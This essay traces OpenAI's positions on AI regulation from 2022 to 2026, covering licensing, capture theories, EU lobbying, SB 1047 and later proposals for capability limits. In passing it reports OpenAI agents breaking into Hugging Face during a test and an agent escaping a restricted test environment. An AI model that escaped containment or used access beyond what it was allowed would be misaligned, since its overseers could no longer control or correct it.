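A licensing threshold based on capability, which Altman preferred, would also cover more developers over time. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. If language models followed the same path, training the $100 million model in the example would eventually cost about $2.3 million, and the licence would cost more than twice that.

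Kapoor and Narayanan opposed licensing because they thought it unenforceable: malicious developers would ignore it, and falling costs would soon produce too many developers to police. They also thought it would concentrate the market and so make some risks worse. If thousands of apps ran on one model, for example, a single security flaw would affect them all. These objections are in some tension, since a rule that nobody can enforce doesn't keep anybody out. Both can hold in a narrower form if the rule stops law-abiding domestic competitors but not criminals or foreign developers. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that a high compute threshold might be more feasible, though they thought it would delay the problem by a few years at most.

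There is also a good reply to the capture argument as a whole, which is that the price of chips already protected OpenAI from start-ups. *Open for Business* (2023), a study of what openness means in AI, found that only organisations with significant resources, nearly always corporations, could build large systems from scratch and deploy them widely. In the example, the $100 million keeps out far more developers than the extra $5 million does. OpenAI would more likely have worried about rivals that could afford the chips, or companies such as Meta that gave their models away. That worry was current in May 2023, when a leaked Google memo said, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI." The blog post *AI Licensing and the Thing About Moats* argued that licences would supply the missing moat, without questioning Altman's good intentions.

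Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and the historian David Moss proposed in 2013 that regulation counts as captured when industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns it away from the public interest. By that standard, one would have to show that a licence would favour OpenAI, that OpenAI sought it for that reason, and that the public would lose by it. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell found several reasons to think that approval rules modelled on those for medicines would fit frontier AI badly if applied simplistically. That could make licensing a mistake even if everyone who proposed it meant well.

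Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, also argued from the effects of licensing. Howard (2023) wrote in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing would concentrate power in unsustainable ways. His objection is stronger if Altman's predictions are right, because the more powerful AI becomes, the more it matters that only a few companies have it. When Booker asked Altman whether concentration was dangerous, Altman answered that it had benefits as well as dangers, and that one benefit was having fewer developers to watch closely.

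The critics had commercial interests too. LeCun's employer published the weights of its models, and Ng ran a fund that invested in AI companies. If such interests were enough to discredit Altman's argument for licensing, they would also discredit the critics' arguments against it.

### Shaping the rules, and advertising the product

Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* gave a less sinister explanation, that a company expecting regulation "might as well seem welcoming to change and help mold it". Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* noted that Google's Sundar Pichai had also come to favour government oversight, and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon echoed Altman's message.

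Altman gained influence. The night before the hearing, he spoke to about 60 lawmakers at a private dinner, and Quartz wrote that he left Washington "largely unscathed—if not empowered". At the hearing, Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to run the new regime. Altman replied, "I love my current job," and, at Kennedy's invitation, offered to recommend other people. Any legislature needs expert advice, but an industry that suggests both the tests and the regulators has considerable power over how it is regulated. As a partial remedy, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) suggested requiring companies to report harmful incidents and undergo third-party audits with government oversight. Officials could then check what the industry told them without drastically increasing their own capacity.

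Companies can also shape policy by influencing which issues policymakers address. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and agenda-setting was the most common channel of industry influence they mentioned, coming up in 15 interviews. The specialists worried mainly about capture that led to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. Proposing a new agency for future models could help a company that wanted delay, since Congress might spend years designing one.

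Altman's testimony offers some support for this suspicion. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked him to commit OpenAI to getting artists' consent before training on their copyrighted work. He said creators deserved control and should benefit, but he did not make the commitment. But he also supported milder measures for existing models and a right for users to keep their data out of training, all of which Congress could have imposed immediately.

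According to the publicity explanation, warnings about AI attract interest because a dangerous technology sounds like a powerful one. In October 2024 Ng wrote in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors. Critics also complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. LeCun gave the exploitation of workers as an example, and Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) blamed the doomsaying on a technology elite with "enormous power to shape the conversation". Altman contributed to that conversation in May 2023, when he and about 375 others signed a public statement about "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI".

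Altman was much less eager to talk about the threat to humanity in front of the Senate. Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about that threat, suggested that he might have meant jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Only after Marcus pointed out that Altman had not answered the question did he say his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Someone using the hearing to advertise an all-powerful product would hardly have passed up that chance. Near the end, Altman also said it was appropriate to have spent most of the day on current risks, though he wanted time for later ones too. The extinction statement and the superintelligence post fit the publicity explanation better than his testimony does.

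### The equity question

Kennedy also asked whether Altman made a lot of money. Altman answered that he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." When Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, Altman said he did the job because he loved it. If he had nothing to gain financially, he would lack the most obvious motive for seeking regulatory capture.

The answer was incomplete. OpenAI's website later said that Altman had an indirect interest through a Y Combinator fund, which had made a small investment in OpenAI before he worked there full-time. In a December 2024 podcast interview, he called this holding tiny and said he had sold another, which he had held through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia. He also owned a large stake in Reddit, which agreed in 2024 to supply its users' posts to OpenAI.

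"No equity" was a fair description of his direct holdings, but a senator asking about money would probably have wanted to hear about the fund. The omission is a reason to read his assurances closely. It is weak evidence of why he wanted licensing, because a tiny indirect holding would be a poor reason to reshape federal law. Owning nothing would not have proved him disinterested either, since he could still want his company to win for power or reputation, or because he thought the world would be safer if it did. OpenAI's employees and investors also had money at stake, whatever he owned.

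The belief that the world would be safer if OpenAI won is the hardest motive to classify, because a person who thinks his own lab is the most careful will sincerely favour rules that hold the others back. One reader of the *OpenAI Email Archives* doubted that ethical motives are usually clearly distinct from self-interest, since people tend to believe what suits them.

### What each explanation predicts

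OpenAI's response to an actual bill should be better evidence of its motives than Altman's statements about himself. An example would be a bill that sets a definite threshold, compulsory tests and penalties, and would delay a model OpenAI is about to sell or make it noticeably more expensive.

If OpenAI wanted rules because it believed the risks were real, it should accept the burden of those rules even when some rivals escape them. It might still oppose a badly written bill, but it should then propose a substitute of similar strength and keep working for that substitute after the bill fails.

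If OpenAI wanted protection from competitors, one would expect it to support a bill that mainly burdens challengers and open-weight developers, and to oppose one that exempts them but covers OpenAI. One would also expect it to favor high fixed costs, and thresholds low enough to cover the companies just behind it.

If OpenAI's aim was to shape or delay regulation, it would be expected to keep praising the idea while objecting to each specific proposal. Blumenthal had often heard this from other industries, which told him they were "all in favor of rules, but not those rules". OpenAI would also be expected to lose interest in legislation once it no longer looked likely.

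The publicity explanation predicts the least about OpenAI's behavior, because a warning can impress investors whether or not Congress acts on it. If publicity were the motive, OpenAI would have little reason to work on the text of the bill, and we would expect it to soften its warnings if they began to frighten customers.

All four explanations predict that OpenAI would praise regulation in general, and all four are compatible with its support for a cheap rule it already follows, such as publishing test results, so neither helps to choose between them. Both a sincere company and a predatory one would support a strict licence for frontier models that OpenAI could afford more easily than its challengers. If OpenAI opposes a state law on the ground that the country needs a single national standard, it could be sincere or seeking delay. Its response to a proposed national law with comparable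 duties and penalties would help to show which.

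## OpenAI's lobbying and later positions, 2022 to 2026

In June 2022, almost a year before Altman's testimony, three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels to discuss the draft EU AI Act. That September, the company sent officials a seven-page white paper on the draft. Perrigo published the paper in TIME on 20 June 2023 and quoted the Commission's records of its meetings, which the magazine had obtained through freedom of information requests.

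### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

Some of the wording proposed for the Act would have made general-purpose AI "high-risk" by default, with duties such as traceability and human oversight. OpenAI objected that GPT-3, ChatGPT's precursor, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, though it accepted that people could put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google had argued that the duties should fall on whoever chose such a use, for example an employer using GPT-3 to screen job applicants. That makes sense for duties that depend on the use, which the developer may know nothing about. But an employer can't meet duties that require inspecting the training data or retraining the model; only the developer can.

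In the white paper, OpenAI asked legislators to drop a proposed amendment that would have made a generative system high-risk if its output could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". It wanted them to rely instead on the Act's rules for labelling AI content. OpenAI also asked for exemptions for modest uses in employment and education, such as drafting a job description or writing exam questions for a person to select from. Finally, it wanted developers to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment beforehand.

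OpenAI got much of what it wanted in the text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023. The text dropped the amendment on human-like content and no longer treated general-purpose AI as high-risk by default. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that a new exemption, for systems that only assist human decisions, "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Makers of powerful "foundation models" got a shorter list of duties in place of the high-risk rules. These duties included risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training data. OpenAI said it had supported the new category.

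The overlap doesn't show that OpenAI caused the changes, because much larger companies had lobbied in the same direction. Parliament's text was a position for negotiations with the member states, not the final law. The Act they adopted in 2024 requires extra testing and risk reduction for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

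OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request and that the Act had since "evolved substantially". The lobbying does not in itself contradict Altman's public calls for regulation, because the systems OpenAI was defending in 2022, GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, were far below the threshold at which he later wanted strict rules.

A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI's staff never explained at the June 2022 meeting what good regulation would look like. In the white paper, OpenAI then offered its own safeguards as a reason for lighter treatment. Leufer complained that the company boasted about those safeguards but refused when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. OpenAI appears to have been trying to shape the rules more than asking for them. It does not appear to have been trying to hurt rivals, since the exemptions would have helped every maker of general-purpose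 AI, including the small ones.

### From voluntary commitments to SB 1047

In July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised internal and external security testing before release, protection of unreleased model weights, and public reports on what their models could and could not do. Most of the promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and nobody could punish a company for breaking them. The companies intended to keep these commitments until binding rules on the same subjects took effect. OpenAI was already doing much of what it promised, so its decision to sign is weak evidence about its motives.

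On 8 September, Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the May hearing, published a legislative framework that matched Altman's testimony more closely. An independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and could audit them. Developers would have to test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. Microsoft's Brad Smith praised the framework at a hearing four days later. OpenAI does not appear to have endorsed it publicly.

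OpenAI had reasons to hesitate over endorsing the senators' framework. It gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence, although Altman had told Hirono that licensing was not for existing models. The senators also wanted to let people sue AI companies and to deny those companies Section 230 protection. But OpenAI could have welcomed the licence and argued for a higher threshold. Its silence is mild evidence that it supported licensing more in principle than as legislation, though the framework never got far enough to force OpenAI to take a position.

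California's Senate Bill 1047, proposed in 2024 by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued those who broke the rules. The bill did not require a licence, and by August Wiener had dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models.

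On 21 August OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener opposing the bill. Kwon argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because the risks concerned national security. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any provision of the bill, and that companies that left California would still be covered if they did business there. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that a bill was under consideration. Anthropic, which had asked for changes and got many of them, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

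OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is the most informative item in its record, because the bill set a definite threshold, required precautions and imposed penalties. It also spared small developers, as Altman had asked. The opposition counts against the theory that OpenAI wanted rules to hold back its rivals. Companies that publish their models' weights complained that the bill would hurt them most, since they cannot shut down other people's copies. Ng and LeCun, who had accused OpenAI of seeking regulatory capture, also opposed the bill.

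The letter fits the shape-or-delay explanation much better. A preference for national rules, which many members of Congress from California shared, could also explain it. But the federal bills OpenAI endorsed that summer were much weaker. The most relevant one, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have made the government's AI Safety Institute permanent so that it could develop voluntary standards. Donald Trump's return to office cannot explain the letter, because OpenAI sent it more than two months before he won the election.

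### Preemption, prior approval and political money

In a March 2025 submission to the White House, which was preparing an AI action plan, OpenAI asked for federal preemption, meaning that national law would override state laws. Under its proposal, companies that worked voluntarily with a federal AI centre would get relief from state regulation of frontier models. OpenAI cited the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures and the progress of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

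Both concerns were reasonable, since a developer could face fifty sets of safety rules for one model and DeepSeek had just released a strong reasoning model. But the plan would have replaced compulsory state duties with a voluntary federal arrangement. If OpenAI had objected only to the differences between state laws, it could have asked for one national law as strict as SB 1047.

Altman went further before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. Its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to follow Europe into a heavy-handed process of prior government approval, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier he had told Kennedy that an agency should license frontier models and that models should pass safety tests before release.

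Cruz's wording invited the answer, and opposing a heavy-handed approval process does not mean opposing every kind. But Altman did not draw that distinction. He told the committee that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of it going too far as he learned more about how the world worked. He wanted a single "light touch" federal framework. This was an honest admission that he had changed his mind. It was also what a Republican Congress and the new administration wanted to hear, and OpenAI needed their help with data centres, energy and export policy.

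OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying grew from about $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Altman gave $1 million of his own money to Trump's inaugural fund. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group supporting Trump, and helped found Leading the Future, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It campaigned for a national framework in place of state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state bill on frontier AI safety.

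The Brockmans donated their own money, not the company's, and Brockman has said he gave it in the interest of OpenAI's mission. The donations are still hard to reconcile with the expectation, in the superintelligence post he signed in 2023, that individual countries would turn voluntary safety practices into law. They favour the reading that OpenAI wanted to delay regulation, but a belief that badly written state laws would give China the lead in AI could also explain them.

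### Binding rules that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI supported some regulation in this period. Days after its letter against SB 1047, it backed another California bill, AB 3211, which would have required watermarks in AI-generated images, video and audio. The bill died without a final vote. In July 2025 OpenAI agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties on transparency, copyright and safety. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, let outsiders test them in many cases, and report serious incidents. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, so signing added fewer obligations than this list suggests, but Meta refused to sign.

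The company's response to California's next attempt was more mixed. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but does not require audits or approval. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI spoke well of it only after Newsom signed it. In December, OpenAI also voiced support for the New York law Bores had sponsored, which Governor Kathy Hochul had brought closer to California's, and repeated its call for federal legislation.

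In spring 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield frontier developers from liability for certain catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Altman had told Hawley at the 2023 hearing that clearer liability law would be a good thing. The Illinois bill would have made the law clearer by limiting the liability of developers such as OpenAI.

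OpenAI was most willing to accept requirements to disclose information and test its own models, which it largely did already. Because these requirements added little burden, its support for them could have been sincere or strategic. That support does disprove the simpler charge that OpenAI opposed all binding rules.

### Standards in place of an agency

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again raised the idea of an international agency. He said the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI, with the ability to respond quickly as circumstances changed. This was less definite than the 2023 post, which had listed the agency's powers. He also said that regulation was urgently needed.

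By September the danger was easier to see. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. The company also reported that AI agents were doing three days of research work for each day its human researchers did (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped for a slowdown.

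On 21 September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI proposed international standards and argued that the United States should lead. According to *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks* (Curi, 2026), national AI safety institutes would help set the standards through a centre in the US Commerce Department, and governments would share a scale for classifying incidents.

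Altman took the plan to the UN Security Council two days later. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that Altman wanted countries to be able to compare evidence and verify compliance, and said the standards should not lock in incumbents. Altman also said companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. This check would come earlier than the release test he had described to Kennedy, but the developer would make the case, and Stanciuc mentions nobody with the power to reject it.

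Altman told the Council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that accountable governments must help. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). His administration might have accepted shared standards run by the Commerce Department, but there was almost no chance it would accept an inspectorate with authority over American companies. That may be why Altman asked for standards, but it would not explain why OpenAI had also retreated from a domestic licence. In late 2026 the company still supported a federal framework and common testing, and it does not appear to have withdrawn Altman's objection to prior approval.

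### "People must remain in control of the future"

People at AI labs and in government were already discussing a cap on how capable models may become. Newton (2026) reported in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that it was a main subject at an early October conference in Berkeley, and thought the Hugging Face break-in was one reason. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman endorsed a version of the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

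They proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which they could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also proposed that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that shares its makers' aims, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). In 2023 they had treated making superintelligence safe as a technical problem to solve, but they now thought a solution might not be enough.

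The suggested measure is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed on 22 November. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. Testers show it text it has never seen and record the probability it assigned to each fragment that actually came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower values of either mean better prediction. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. With natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct fragment rose from about 37% to 47%.

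A limit would set a loss that no developer's model may go below until the developer meets a condition. OpenAI wanted the first condition to be that people can still monitor what the models do. Loss provides the unit of measurement that the yearly limit in the 2023 post lacked. OpenAI also published its own scores, which it had long kept private.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan found serious problems with this measure in a reply on 4 December. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at one company is not comparable to 0.76 at another. Perplexity also reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The Rupture Brief gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability because OpenAI gave o1 more training after pretraining. A cap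 on perplexity would treat the two models the same. It would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. Kaplan thought this might be more dangerous.

The private code creates another difficulty, because nobody outside a company can check scores based on a text the company keeps secret. If all the companies used the same published text, anyone could check the scores, but a company could inflate its score by training its model on the text. An outside examiner could run one secret text on every model, but would need access to the models and the companies' trust. Kaplan's reply does mention using outside evaluators inside the companies.

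The November statement named no such examiner and gave no timetable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observed that it also left out where the first limit should be and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

| | Post of May 2023 | Statement of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | Leading developers by agreement, or governments through a joint project | Developers by agreement, with society deciding how far AI should exceed people |
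| Unit of measurement | None for the yearly limit; capability or computation for the agency's threshold | Perplexity, as a suggestion |
| Who enforces it | A new organisation for the yearly limit; an agency like the IAEA to inspect and audit | Nobody named |
| What happens to a developer that refuses | The agency could restrict deployment | Not stated |

If four companies accepted a limit and a fifth exceeded it, the agency in OpenAI's 2023 plan could inspect the fifth company and restrict its models, at least if that company's government cooperated. Under the 2026 plan, the four would have to let the fifth get ahead or give up the limit. OpenAI itself argued that shared rules are needed so that cautious labs don't fall behind, but the 2026 plan doesn't prevent this because any lab can ignore the limit.

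Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for legislation the same day. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei rejected a complete pause, as OpenAI had in 2023. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that he also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Landymore mocked Altman for worrying about the speed of a technology he was building. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of "saying there are no limits".

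Downes is right that the text does not yet require anything of OpenAI. But OpenAI presented it as a starting point for shared standards, and in September it had paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause is better evidence of real concern than the statement, because leaving computers idle is much more expensive than issuing a statement, though OpenAI could also have stopped for fear of lawsuits or another embarrassing incident. A binding limit would hurt its business far more, and on the same day that Amodei outlined a law to impose one, OpenAI asked for an agreement among companies.
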